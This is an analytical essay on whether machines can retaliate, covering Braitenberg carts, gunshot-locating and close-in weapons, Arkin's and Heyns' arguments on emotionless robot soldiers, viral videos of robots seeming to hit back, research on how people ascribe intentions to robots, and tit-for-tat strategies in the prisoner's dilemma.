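Engineers have built such carts. *Braitenberg Creatures* (Hogg, Martin and Resnick, 1991) describes twelve small robots made from LEGO bricks with simple circuits inside. Their parts included light and touch sensors, the only sensors a retaliating cart needs.

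### The smallest machine that retaliates

Suppose we add a bump switch and a timer to the cart with crossed wires. The cart stands still until something presses the switch, and then its light sensors control its wheels for ten seconds. A man wearing a head torch kicks the cart and cracks its casing, and it turns towards him and charges. If it averages 0.3 metres per second, it can travel three metres before it stops, so it will reach him if he stays close, and if it then bruises his ankle, it has retaliated.

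But the cart has no information about the man. Its switch registers pressure, so a falling book would set it off too. The cart steers by light, so if the man has no torch and a child across the room is holding one, it charges the child. If a chair is in the way, the cart pushes against it. The timer is the cart's only memory, and it stores only how long ago something pressed the switch.

If the bump switch is at the front, the cart also presses it whenever it runs into something, and its wiring does not distinguish this from being hit. So when the cart reaches the man's torch, the collision sets it going for another ten seconds, and it may keep pushing at him until its battery runs down, which an onlooker would probably call fury.

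Braitenberg thought it was much harder to guess a mechanism from behaviour than to build one that produces the behaviour. He called this the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention", according to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a programmer's introduction to a simulation of the carts. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he gives two reasons. Many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so an onlooker can't be certain which one is in the box without opening it. An onlooker also has to search for the answer, while an inventor only has to follow the consequences of a design.

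Someone who sees the man kick our cart and get hit could suppose that it recognises faces, that a person is steering it from the next room, or that it has a bump switch and follows light. If the man gave the torch to somebody else before the next kick and the cart then hit that person, this would be strong evidence against face recognition. But the onlooker would have to think of the torch, and a person with a remote control could still imitate any of the other mechanisms.

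The cart shows that a machine can charge at its attacker without having a motive, but not that human revenge is only a switch and a timer. Smart quotes a caution from Mirolli and Parisi that building a system that reproduces a phenomenon gives us a possible explanation of it, but no certainty that the explanation is right.

### Weapons that find the source of an attack

The cart finds its attacker only if he is carrying a light. Military engineers have worked much harder on this problem, and their systems can locate a gunman from a single shot.

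In October 2005 iRobot and Boston University's Photonics Center introduced REDOWL, a set of sensors for a small tracked robot called the PackBot (*Laser-based sniper detection system unveiled for army robot*, Laser Focus World). REDOWL's microphones detect the sound of a shot, and the unit works out its direction by comparing when the sound reaches each microphone, how loud it is there, and which frequencies it contains. Deligeorges, Zosuls and colleagues modelled this method on the human inner ear and brainstem (*Robots That Listen*, 2006).

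The timing alone gives a good deal of information. For a distant sound and two microphones,

delay = distance between the microphones × sin(angle) ÷ speed of sound

where the angle is measured from straight ahead. If the microphones are 0.2 metres apart, a sound from directly to one side reaches the nearer microphone about 0.6 thousandths of a second before the other. Half that delay means that the sound came from 30 degrees off centre. (The spacing here is invented.) Echoes from buildings make the real problem much harder. Deligeorges and colleagues nevertheless reported errors of less than 2 degrees in outdoor tests with live fire. At a range of 200 metres, an error of 2 degrees would put the aim about seven metres to one side.

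REDOWL then turns an infrared camera and a laser rangefinder in that direction, and soldiers decide whether to shoot. StrategyPage's *Robots Allowed to Point, But Not Shoot* (2007) says that the camera and laser point to any gunshot in the area, presumably including one fired by a friend. A reader's comment on Slashdot's *Army Eyes Anti-Sniper Robot* (2005), a weak source, says that testers imitated gunshots by striking pieces of metal, and that REDOWL aimed at those. John McHale, who reported on a demonstration, and Electronic Design's *They Only Get One Shot* both compared the robot to a hunting dog pointing at its prey, which is a good comparison because the dog does this without holding a grudge against the prey.

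Artillery radar similarly tracks a shell for part of its flight, and a computer extends the path backwards to the ground to locate the gun. Suppose a shell is 1,000 metres up, climbing at 175 metres per second and moving horizontally at 300. Gravity slows its climb by about 10 metres per second every second, so five seconds earlier it was climbing at 225. Its average climb over those five seconds was 200 metres per second, so it rose the full 1,000 metres in that time, and the gun is about 1,500 metres back along the ground. A real system also has to allow for air resistance and the height of the ground. The system gives its own side's artillery a position to aim at, and an officer normally decides whether to fire. By then the gun may have moved, in which case the return fire will hit anyone who is there instead.

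With automatic close-in guns, the crew makes the decision to fire much earlier, by switching on the automatic mode. After that, nobody need decide whether to fire at a particular missile. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, described two American examples in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). Phalanx, which protects warships, automatically detects, tracks and engages missiles and aircraft. C-RAM can automatically destroy incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Such a gun uses radar to follow the incoming object and calculates where it will be when the bullets arrive. If the bullets take one second to reach a missile crossing at 300 metres per second, the gun must aim 300 metres ahead of it. Heyns warns that even if someone is watching and can override such a machine, it may act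 too fast for the override to be much use.

A ship's close-in gun that shoots down a missile does not harm the people who launched the missile, so it has not retaliated against them. When the gun fires at a piloted aircraft, it could be defending the ship, usually before the pilot has done any damage.

### The claim that robots would not take revenge

A robot without anger might be a more restrained soldier than a person. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose research the US Army was funding, made this argument in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and in an article drawn from it, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He argued that robots could eventually behave better in war than human soldiers do, without claiming that they would behave perfectly.

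He had some evidence that anger matters. In a US Surgeon General's office survey of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq, reported in 2006, about one in ten said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property when this wasn't necessary. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. Those who had lost a member of their team also reported more ethical violations. The survey relied on soldiers' own reports and doesn't prove that anger caused the mistreatment, but its results fit what military historians have written about troops who suffer heavy losses and seek revenge.

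Arkin also argued that a robot need not put its own survival first. A frightened soldier may shoot at a figure in a doorway because waiting could get him killed. Heyns makes the same comparison and says a robot could move closer to identify the person and fire only if the person fires first. Both men therefore treat returning fire as a form of restraint, although the same rule makes Braitenberg's cart look vindictive once we add a bump switch.

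Heyns wrote that autonomous weapons would typically not act out of "revenge, panic, anger, spite, prejudice or fear". Arkin is more cautious in *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, where he treats the absence of anger as a design choice. He says that engineers *can* build robots that do not exhibit fear, anger, frustration or revenge, and mentions that some commercial robots, such as Sony's robot dog AIBO, already had emotions engineered into them.

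The claim is plausible for the weapons that Arkin and Heyns had in mind. A gunshot locator does not resent the gunman, and adding a weapon would not change that. But Arkin goes further, listing a dozen reasons why people kill civilians in war and saying that all of these forms of thinking are alien to current artificial intelligence. The list includes revenge, which he describes as emotional striking back, but also punishing a population to change its behaviour and killing because it helps to win the war. The last two do not require emotion, and a machine that pursued victory without the right limits might well kill civilians for either reason.

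### Whose motive it is

A machine without anger can also carry out a retaliatory policy. Suppose snipers in a village kill three of a commander's men. Perhaps out of anger, he connects a gunshot locator to a mortar and sets it to fire twenty bombs at the source of every shot from the village for the next month.

Whether this is revenge depends on the commander's motive. It is deterrence if he only wants to discourage the snipers from firing again, and revenge if he would have done the same even knowing they would never fire at his men again. The mortar behaves identically in both cases, so we couldn't learn his motive by watching it for the whole month.

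Anscombe's point that a reason should be open to correction also suggests that the motive is the commander's. Suppose he learns that his men died when their own ammunition exploded. He no longer has any reason for revenge on the village, and if he is at all reasonable he will call it off. But the mortar, which never held his false belief about the deaths, will keep returning fire until somebody changes the setting.

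We already describe simpler devices this way. A landowner who rigs a shotgun to a door, so that it fires at anyone who breaks in, may be taking revenge for last year's burglary, but nobody thinks the shotgun is. A man who hires a killer may want revenge even if the killer only wants the money. The killer at least has a motive of his own and intends the death, while the mortar has no motive and doesn't intend anyone's death.

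The people responsible for a weapon can also have different motives. The engineers who designed the locator may have wanted to protect patrols, and the soldier who switched it on may have wanted to obey an order. If the commander's anger passes and he forgets about the setting, the mortar may retaliate on the tenth day, when nobody wants it to. A human soldier would have had ten days to calm down or refuse. Georgia Tech (2009), summarizing Arkin's views, acknowledged that machines without a desire for revenge would not feel sympathy or empathy either.

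Arkin proposes programming robots with the laws of war and giving them the right to refuse an unethical order. A mortar that followed those laws would not shell a village in reprisal. But among his critics' objections, Arkin lists the danger that "immoral, irresponsible, or reckless individuals" will control the overrides. His robots could prevent the revenge that soldiers take in the heat of the moment, which would be worthwhile, judging by the Surgeon General's figures. They would do much less to prevent revenge planned by someone with the authority to change their settings.

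A machine's motive could be its own even if, as Braitenberg remarks of his vehicles, there is nothing in the machine that we have not put there. Evolution and upbringing put resentment into people, and we don't say that a man's revenge belongs to his genes or his parents. Whether a machine has a motive depends on what its makers put in. The commander gave the mortar only a rule that connects shots with mortar bombs. If an engineer built a machine that treated damage as bad for it, kept track of who had caused it, and gave up its plan to retaliate when it learned that it had the wrong man, there would be a case for saying that the motive was the machine's.

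### The critics and the UN talks

Some critics think that removing emotions would also remove their benefits. IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* doubts that a true artificial conscience is possible without emotions such as guilt and grief, and notes that Arkin himself had to consider building them in. Heyns says that life-and-death decisions may require compassion and intuition, which people might have and robots definitely do not. He also argues that fear is useful because people's reluctance to die, lose loved ones or kill restrains governments from going to war. In *Robots in War*, Lin, Bekey and Abney accept that robots would be free of anger and vengeance but still see serious risks in using them.

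Arkin could answer that a robot only needs to behave as a compassionate person would, whatever it feels. That is a fair reply if engineers can specify the behaviour in advance. Heyns doubts that they always can, because a robot might have to recognise that a soldier is trying to surrender or that a man carrying a large piece of metal is a civilian.

Heyns wanted countries to suspend work on such weapons while they discussed them, and the discussions continue. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners had called for treaty negotiations to begin immediately. But UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

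### The six questions

Heyns mentions a weapon that only returns fire, and thinks it might meet legal requirements on a traditional battlefield. The table compares the cart with a simple version of that weapon, made by connecting a gunshot locator to a gun.

| Question | Cart with a bump switch | Gun that returns fire |
|---|---|---|
| Is the damage bad for it, and done by someone? | No. It registers only pressure. | No. It responds to the sound of a shot, even one that misses. |
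| Does it keep a record of who did it? | No. It has only a timer. | It stores a direction and a distance, but no identity. |
| Is the response aimed at that one? | Only if he has the brightest light. | It aims at the place the shot came from, whoever is there. |
| Does it find other means when blocked? | No. It pushes against the obstacle. | No. It can aim again after another shot, but it has no other method. |
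| Does it respond with nothing to gain later? | Yes. | Yes, unless someone has programmed it to hold back. |
| Does "it wants revenge" predict anything extra? | No. It predicts that the cart will ignore the child with the torch. | No. It predicts that the gun will keep after a gunman who has moved and stopped firing. |

The "yes" answers are misleading. When a person strikes back with nothing to gain, this suggests revenge because people usually consider what they will gain. The cart and the gun can't consider this, and would respond the same way whether striking back was useful, useless or disastrous for them. A "yes" to the fifth question is therefore evidence of a motive only in a machine that can take the consequences into account and sometimes holds back because of them.

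## Films of robots that seem to hit back, and what viewers read into them

A cart that charges at a lamp can look angry to someone who hasn't seen its wiring. A robot with arms and legs can look angry even more easily, particularly in a short film that begins with somebody mistreating it. Two such films have persuaded viewers that a robot had lost its temper. One film contained no robot, and the other probably did, but nobody has publicly established what made that robot kick.

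### The Corridor Digital film

Boston Dynamics, the maker of Spot, has published videos in which its employees mistreat its robots to show how well they recover. In a 2015 video they kick Spot, and in another a man with a hockey stick knocks a box out of the grip of Atlas, the company's humanoid robot. Many viewers found this abusive, and the company began adding a note that the treatment "does not irritate or harm the robot".

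On 15 June 2019 Corridor Digital, which makes special-effects videos, published its own version. An Atlas tries to carry boxes while people kick it, insult it, spray paint in its face and finally shoot at it. The robot then pulls the hockey stick out of a man's hands and throws it down. It hits and kicks its tormentors, then makes them carry boxes at gunpoint.

The robot was computer-generated. Bartneck and Keijsers explain in *The morality of abusing a robot* (2020) that the company recorded a man in a tracksuit performing the robot's movements, then fitted a digital Atlas over him. They say the result fooled nearly everyone.

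Viewers who saw revenge in the film read the movements correctly. Throwing away the stick might be self-defence, but the robot didn't need to make its attackers carry boxes to be safe from them. That part of the story puts the engineers through some of what they did to the robot. But the movements came from an actor playing a victim who has had enough, so the film is evidence of what revenge looks like, not of what any robot would do.

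### The shop in Saratov

The other film is security-camera footage from Volga Store, an electronics shop in the Russian city of Saratov, where a small humanoid robot called Syoma works as a "technical consultant". At the start, according to Mint's *Russian store robot video viral*, a customer shakes hands with an employee and then offers his hand to the robot. The robot does not take it, and the man gives it a light push.

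*Humanoid Robot Fights Back After Getting Shoved* (Tangermann, 2026) best describes what happens after the shove. The robot recoils slightly, starts playing cheesy fighting music and drops into a wide-legged stance. It then throws high kicks while two clerks try to restrain it, and one kick appears to hit a clerk in the groin. About twenty seconds later, it stops abruptly and raises its arms. The shop reported no injuries.

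Some journalists wrote about the robot as though it had a grievance. The Czech report *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem* (Aktuálně.cz) described clerks trying to stop a robot that was determined to continue on its path of revenge. Ameesha S (2026) collected viewers' comments in *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store*. One viewer wrote that the robot "has its pride too, after all". Another wrote that it doesn't attack right away, but first tries to stay calm and "ends up giving in to its anger".

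The second commenter saw a struggle for self-control in the short pause between the push and the first kick. Tom's Guide's *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store* notes that an employee in a black shirt appears to touch the robot's back during that pause. The robot may have reacted to his touch, or he may have pressed a button that put it into a fighting mode, in which case the pause could have been the time he took to reach the button.

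### What could have started the kicks

Mint lists several possible causes, including a balance reflex, a faulty orientation sensor, a person with a remote control and a promotional stunt. A balance reflex like Spot's could explain why Syoma recoiled and perhaps why it swung its arms. It does not explain the music or why Syoma lifted one leg high in the air, which a robot about to fall over should not do. A faulty sensor might make a robot stagger, but it would not explain the music either.

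A stored fighting routine fits the music, the stance and the kicks much better. ENTER.CO's *Robot humanoide es empujado por un cliente y parece responder con patadas* notes that the Chinese company Unitree offers both combat routines and remote control for its G1 humanoid. Tangermann thinks Syoma looks like a G1, but ENTER.CO says nobody has confirmed the model or shown that the robot's movements came from a combat routine.

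Something still had to start the routine. An employee could have started it by touching the robot's back, or someone out of view could have used a controller. A programmer might also have set the routine to start when the robot was pushed. Only in that last case would the push have caused the kicks without anyone deciding at that moment that the robot should kick.

There are also good reasons to suspect that the shop planned the scene. It often uses Syoma in its advertising, and Aktuálně.cz mentions a comic series in which the robot goes on a date. The shop also joked in its statement about the incident. It called the cause a mystery, said Syoma was undergoing a "restart of emotions", and added that the customer had got away with a slight fright and perhaps a new iPhone. A shop that believed its robot had attacked a customer would have reason to be more careful, though some shops would joke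 anyway.

Tom's Guide concluded that the footage was likely faked, though not with AI. The reporter's main evidence was that a woman behind the desk seems unfazed by the fight, but he admitted that she may just not care. This evidence is weak, and the employee's hand on the robot's back is a stronger sign. On 3 September, Jin (2026) had already reported the theory that the video was staged, in *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине*. Five days later, according to El Periódico's *La verdad sobre el vídeo del robot que patea a un cliente* (2026), more people online were coming to believe that it was a promotion, while other viewers thought that a person had steered the robot or that AI had generated the video.

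These explanations are compatible. The shop could have asked a friend to push the robot and an employee to press the button that started a stored routine. Or the customer may have been genuine and an employee played a joke on him. The footage does not show whether the customer knew what was coming, whether the robot received a command, or who or what gave it. The reported dates also conflict. According to Mint, the shop posted the video on Monday 31 August, but in a statement that Aktuálně.cz dates to a Wednesday, the shop said the incident happened "yesterday".

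If an employee did start the kicks, they are not evidence that anyone retaliated. The customer had not pushed the employee, who most likely wanted to get a laugh or sell phones.

### The same blows from a man and from a robot

Corridor Digital's method produced two versions of the scene, one in which the actor is bullied and hits back, and one in which a robot makes exactly the same movements. The company gave both to Bartneck and Keijsers, who used them to test whether people judge the same behaviour differently when a robot is involved.

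They cut each version into 16 clips. In 14 of them people abuse the man or the robot, and in the other two the man or the robot fights back. They recruited 166 native English speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them a dollar each for about ten minutes' work. Each participant was randomly assigned to the human version or the robot version, and watched the 14 clips of abuse in random order, then the two clips of fighting back.

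After each clip, participants rated how acceptable the behaviour was on a seven-point scale: forbidden, unacceptable, frowned upon, discretionary, suggested, called for, required. They also rated how violent it was, how abusive it was, and how much it was intended to harm, from "not at all" to "very much".

Bartneck and Keijsers then removed 39 people who had seen the film before, thought it looked unrealistic, or both. This left 127, of whom 59 had watched the man and 68 the robot. The table gives their average ratings of acceptability, with the standard deviation (how much the ratings varied) in brackets.

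| Clips | Man | Robot | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People abuse him or it (14 clips) | 2.40 (0.49) | 2.53 (0.80) | 0.275 |
| He or it fights back (2 clips) | 3.74 (1.45) | 2.99 (1.33) | 0.003 |

Participants thought it about equally wrong to abuse either victim, but when the victim fought back, they were more lenient towards the man. They rated his behaviour close to "discretionary" and the same behaviour by the robot as "frowned upon". The gap of 0.75 points is a moderate difference, about half a standard deviation. Whether the fighter was a man or a robot accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, so their ratings differed mostly for other reasons.

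The researchers had expected no difference. To find out where it came from, they tested whether people disliked the robot's response because it looked more abusive to them. The robot's behaviour scored 1.08 points higher than the man's for abusiveness. Among people who had watched the same version, each extra point for abusiveness went with a drop of 0.51 in acceptability. The total difference therefore divides into two parts:

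total difference = difference left over + (extra abusiveness × drop in acceptability per point)

−0.74 = −0.19 + (1.08 × −0.51)

(The total is −0.74 rather than −0.75 because of rounding.) The remaining −0.19 is small enough to be due to chance. Bartneck and Keijsers conclude that people found the robot's response less acceptable entirely because they found it more abusive.

That conclusion is less informative than it sounds. The same people gave both ratings, one after the other, and "abusive" already expresses moral disapproval. Someone who thinks a robot should not hit people will probably call its blows abusive as well, so the statistical results would look much the same if disapproval came first.

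### What the ratings leave open

The rating of intention to harm bears most directly on motive. If people thought the robot meant its blows as much as the man did, or more, they were ascribing an intention to it. Bartneck and Keijsers collected these ratings for all 16 clips, but they did not publish a comparison of the ratings for the man and the robot when they fight back. They also gave participants a questionnaire about how much mind the man or the robot had. They report that its items agreed well with one another, but not whether the man or the robot scored higher.

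So the experiment doesn't establish that people thought the robot was taking revenge. A participant might have disapproved of its kicks because she thought it was vindictive, or simply because she thought machines shouldn't hit people, as she would if a forklift truck ran into someone.

The researchers suggest three explanations for the difference. People may think that a robot deserves protection from harm but has no right to defend itself. They may expect robots to be more rational than people, so an emotional reaction seems worse coming from a robot. Or a robot that fights back may frighten them because of stories about robots that rise up against their makers.

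The first explanation draws on a study by Kahn and colleagues, in which experimenters shut a humanoid robot called Robovie in a closet while it protested. Among the 15-year-olds, a little over half considered this harmful treatment of Robovie wrong, but fewer than one in ten objected to people owning and selling it. Many people take a similar view of animals. They may think it cruel to beat a dog but still want the dog put down for biting the man who beat it.

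Bartneck and Keijsers also argue that participants probably saw the robot as humanlike. They reason that if people objected to abusive behaviour no matter who the victim was, they should not have treated the robot differently when it fought back. This doesn't follow. Without thinking that the robot has feelings, a person can object to kicking it because of what that reveals about the kicker, and object to a robot kicking people because people get hurt.

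Another limit is that everyone saw the robot fight back last, after 14 clips of abuse, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the provocation mattered. Participants who saw the robot kick a man without that history might have judged it more harshly or given it the same rating. The experiment also had no footage of a robot attacking people unprovoked for comparison.

Removing 39 people may have affected the results too. On a questionnaire about things like fish and the environment, they were less inclined to ascribe minds to non-human things, averaging 2.31 on a five-point scale against 2.63 for the rest. The remaining sample was therefore slightly more prone than the full sample to anthropomorphism, the habit of ascribing human mental traits to a thing because it looks or moves like something that has them. When Bartneck and Keijsers put everyone back in, no result gained or lost statistical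 significance, but the gap for the abuse clips widened a little, to 2.41 for the man and 2.61 for the robot (p = 0.076). It is safer to say that they found no clear difference between abusing a man and abusing a robot than that people regard the two as equally wrong.

### How little it takes to see an intention

People read intentions into things much simpler than Atlas. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animated film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a box. They asked one group only to describe the film, and nearly all of that group told a story about living beings, usually people, who fought, chased and hid.

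Later researchers have identified some of the cues. *A Multi-Category Theory of Intention* (Admoni and Scassellati, 2012) describes an experiment by Gao, Newman and Scholl in which one shape, the "wolf", pursues another, the "sheep". Viewers reliably see a chase when the wolf heads almost straight for the sheep, but not when its path strays further from the direct line, even though it is still closing in. Viewers of Syoma had the same cue, because the robot advanced almost straight at the customer after he pushed it.

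Admoni and Scassellati distinguish this from a more demanding kind of ascription, in which the observer thinks the agent has a view of someone else's mind. Their example is a boy called Billy. When Billy carries his toys to the toy chest, we see that he has a goal. When he waits until his mother isn't looking and hides his shoes in the chest, we see that he also has an idea of what she knows.

When viewers see revenge in these films, they are usually adding it themselves. A viewer can see the robot Syoma as chasing the customer who pushed it just by assuming it has a goal. To see it as avenging an insult, she also has to assume that it understood the push as deliberate, or at least as something the customer should answer for. Only the order of events in the footage suggests this.

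A small change in a robot's behaviour can nevertheless lead people to read more into it. Short and colleagues had a robot play rock-paper-scissors against people and sometimes cheat. When the robot lost a round and announced "I win!", people tended to think it was broken. When it looked at the other player's hand and then changed its own to a winning one, they were much more likely to describe it with active verbs. Admoni and Scassellati add, from informal observation in their laboratory, that people find it hard to stop seeing a robot as an agent once they have started. If that is right, viewers who first saw Syoma as a robot with wounded pride may keep seeing it that way even after reading about the employee's hand.

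### People ascribe perception more readily than pain

*The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2019) reviews several studies on the mental states people ascribe to robots, and the results do not agree very well. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) found that people credit robots with memory, planning and thought but not with experiences such as fear, pain and pleasure.

In a 2010 study, the philosophers Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery gave people short stories about a simple robot. In one story the robot picks out a red box from among boxes of other colours, and in another it moves away after a box gives it an electric shock. People were fairly willing to agree that the robot saw red, but not that it felt pain. Sytsma and Machery concluded that people deny robots states that feel good or bad, such as pain and anger, but not all experience. Buckwalter and Phelan later found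 that the answers also depend on what job the robot is supposed to do.

Pain and anger matter most here. If Sytsma and Machery are right, most ordinary people would deny that a robot was angry about being shot, even though many would accept that it saw who did it. They would then think the robot lacks the resentment that Rosebury's definition of revenge requires.

But people who commented on the Saratov video freely ascribed anger to Syoma. The way researchers ask the question seems to explain part of this difference. When Fiala and colleagues let people say either that a robot "knew" where a box was or that it had "identified" the box's location, people preferred "identified", which doesn't attribute a mental state to the robot. Thellman and Ziemke also cite research by Fussell and colleagues in which a person could describe a robot's behaviour in mental terms and then deny, when asked directly,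 that it had a mind.

In 2019, Serena Marchesi and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure whether people prefer mental or mechanical explanations of a robot's actions. It shows photographs of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, in everyday scenes, and people indicate which explanation fits better. They leaned somewhat towards the mechanical explanations but chose mental ones in many cases. The same year, Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle compared how people explain the actions of robots and of other people in their own words. People used the same kinds of explanation for both, including the agent's reasons, though not equally often. Explaining a robot's actions by giving its reasons is therefore ordinary, and a commenter who does so may mean no more by it than someone who gives a triangle's reasons for hiding in a box.

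### Ascribing a motive and being right about it

Thellman and Ziemke think that researchers have often confused four different questions. Applied to Syoma, they are:

- Does the robot have a mind?
- Do people believe that it has one?
- Which mental states do people ascribe to it when they describe what it does?
- Does ascribing those states help people predict what it will do?

They use Donald Duck to show why the questions need separating. When he chases the chipmunks Chip and Dale because they are stealing his popcorn, everyone understands that he is angry with them, though no adult believes that an angry duck exists. In the same way, someone who is sure that Syoma cannot feel anger can still give a good description of the video by saying "Syoma lost its temper".

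The experiments with triangles, boxes and photographs concern what people ascribe to things or believe about them. Even if every viewer saw revenge in a film, or every survey respondent called Syoma a machine, that would not be evidence of whether the robot wanted revenge. Thellman and Ziemke consider it beyond dispute that people treat robots as having beliefs and desires, but they point out that hardly anyone has tested whether this helps people predict what robots will do.

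Dennett would not separate the first question from the last so sharply. Thellman and Ziemke say that one can accept his claims about prediction without accepting his claims about minds.

Thellman and Ziemke recommend using the false-belief task, which psychologists developed to study how people understand one another, to find out whether the predictions work. An observer watches an agent see where an object is. Somebody moves the object while the agent is away, and the observer then has to predict where the agent will look for it. An observer who considers only the object's real location will get the answer wrong, so a correct prediction shows that the observer has taken account of what the agent believes.

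The task is easy to adapt to revenge. Suppose that Anna pushes a robot from behind and steps aside, and the robot turns round to find Boris standing there. An observer who thinks the robot wants revenge should predict that it will go for Boris, because it wrongly believes he pushed it. But kicking Boris might only mean that the robot kicks whatever is in front of it. To test this, Boris should walk away to one side while Anna comes and stands in front of the robot. If the robot follows Boris past Anna, it is acting on something like a mistaken belief about who pushed it. If it kicks Anna instead, it has kicked the real culprit, but only because she was in front of it, and assuming that it wanted revenge did not help the observer predict this.

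### Is Syoma a person, a machine or a puppet?

Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that people treat social robots as either agents or machines. A customer can't predict Syoma's behavior from the design stance, because he doesn't know its program and can't infer much about it from the robot's human shape. Yet if he takes the intentional stance, as he would with a shop assistant, he will expect Syoma to shake his hand. He also knows that it is not a person. So neither stance seems to describe what he is doing.

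In "Social robots as depictions of social agents" (2023), Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer argued that people understand social robots much as they understand ventriloquists' dummies and hand puppets. A child who talks to a puppet responds to the character, but she knows that the puppet is cloth with somebody's hand inside.

This account fits the Saratov video well. Volga Store has given Syoma a name, a job and a love life, and many of the comments read like remarks about a character in a comedy. Viewers who think of the robot as a puppet will also, rightly, suspect that a person is behind its actions. A hand appears on the robot's back just before the kicks.

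The two stances the argument rejects predict Syoma's behaviour less well, at least for someone who has only the video. Syoma turned towards the employees when they tried to hold it, and after about twenty seconds it stopped. A viewer who thought it was angry with the customer would have expected it to stay angry with him. A viewer who took it for a shop robot that greets customers would not have expected any kicks.

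But this depends on what the viewer knows, and it doesn't show that the stances are unsuited to the robot. If the employee in the black shirt had known which button started the fighting routine and how long the routine lasted, he could have predicted every kick from the design stance. If somebody was steering the robot, the best way to predict its movements would have been to take the intentional stance towards that person, as with Roscoe and Trooper Ragosa. The puppet account explains how people can enjoy Syoma's anger without believing in it, but it would not have helped the clerk avoid being kicked.

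### The six questions

The Corridor Digital robot would do well on the six questions, because the filmmakers wrote the story that way. Syoma is harder to assess, and several answers depend on who or what was controlling it.

*Is the damage bad for the machine, and done by someone?* No one reported any damage from the push. Syoma may have registered it as a tilt of the body, like a bump from a door. The fighting music is meant for an audience, so it doesn't show that Syoma took the push as an affront.

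*Does it keep a record of who did it?* Nobody has published evidence that Syoma stored any information about the customer. If a person was controlling the robot, the operator knew who had pushed it, so the robot didn't need a stored record.

*Is the response aimed at whoever did it?* At first it was, since Syoma moved towards the customer. But the only person it appears to have hit was a clerk. A stored routine would strike anyone who stood close enough, and an angry person in a scuffle could also hit a bystander by accident.

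*Does it find another way when the first is blocked?* When the clerks got in its way, Syoma kept kicking and didn't try to get around them to reach the customer, whereas the cheating robot in the rock-paper-scissors experiment found a second way to win.

*Does it respond when it has nothing to gain later?* The customer was already backing away, so the later kicks were not needed to stop him. But if Syoma was running a stored routine, those kicks are no more evidence of a motive than a similar response was from the cart with the bump switch.

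If Syoma wanted revenge, we would also expect it to leave the clerks alone and keep looking for the customer, and not to have fought if nobody had pushed it. The first prediction failed. The shop could test the second by pressing whatever the employee pressed without pushing the robot first, and then by pushing it with everyone's hands off the controls. If Syoma fights in the first test and only steadies itself in the second, the push did not cause the kicks, except perhaps by prompting an employee to use the controls.

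## Programs that punish defection in repeated games

Nobody outside the shop can be sure that the push made Syoma kick. But anyone can read the code of some much simpler programs and see that they retaliate. These programs play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

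Defecting always scores more in a single round: 5 points instead of 3 against a player who cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 against one who defects. But if both players defect, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3 by cooperating. If they play repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before, so defecting in one round may lower a player's score in later rounds.

### Six rounds of tit for tat

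Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) recounts how this rule beat far more elaborate ones in the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Here it plays six rounds against an opponent who defects once.

| Round | Opponent | Tit for tat | Opponent's points | Tit for tat's points |
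|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | 17 | 17 |

The opponent gained 2 points by defecting in round 3 and lost 3 in round 4, so it finished 1 point worse off than if it had cooperated throughout.

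Tit for tat's defection in round 4 is retaliation, since it leaves the opponent three points worse off and happens because the opponent defected in round 3. Tit for tat also has a record of the offence and a definite target. In a tournament with many players, it punishes only those who defected against it, because it responds only to moves in the current match. Yet "copy the other player's last move" describes everything it does after the first round, so adding that it felt cheated in round 3 would not improve our predictions.

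The rule also punishes accidental defections. If two copies of tit for tat play each other and one defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round, the first defects in the round after that, and they keep alternating. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 it would get for mutual cooperation. Each program stores only the previous move, even though the exchange looks like a feud.

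Other rules that Payne and Alloui-Cros used look even more human. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the match. Gradual responds to each defection with as many defections as the opponent has committed so far, then cooperates for two rounds so that cooperation can resume. Someone who saw only the moves might think that grim trigger bears grudges and that Gradual has a sense of proportion.

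### When permanent punishment keeps a partner honest

Suppose you are playing against grim trigger, and after every round there is a chance *w* of another. If you always cooperate, you can expect

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − *w*)

If you defect now, you get 5, and then 1 in each later round, because grim trigger will never cooperate again and your best reply is to defect too:

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* ÷ (1 − *w*)

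Cooperating is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so

*w* ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

Defecting gains you 2 points now but loses you 2 in every later round, so you gain nothing overall if you can expect at least one more round on average. If the chance of another round is always one half, the expected number of further rounds is exactly one.

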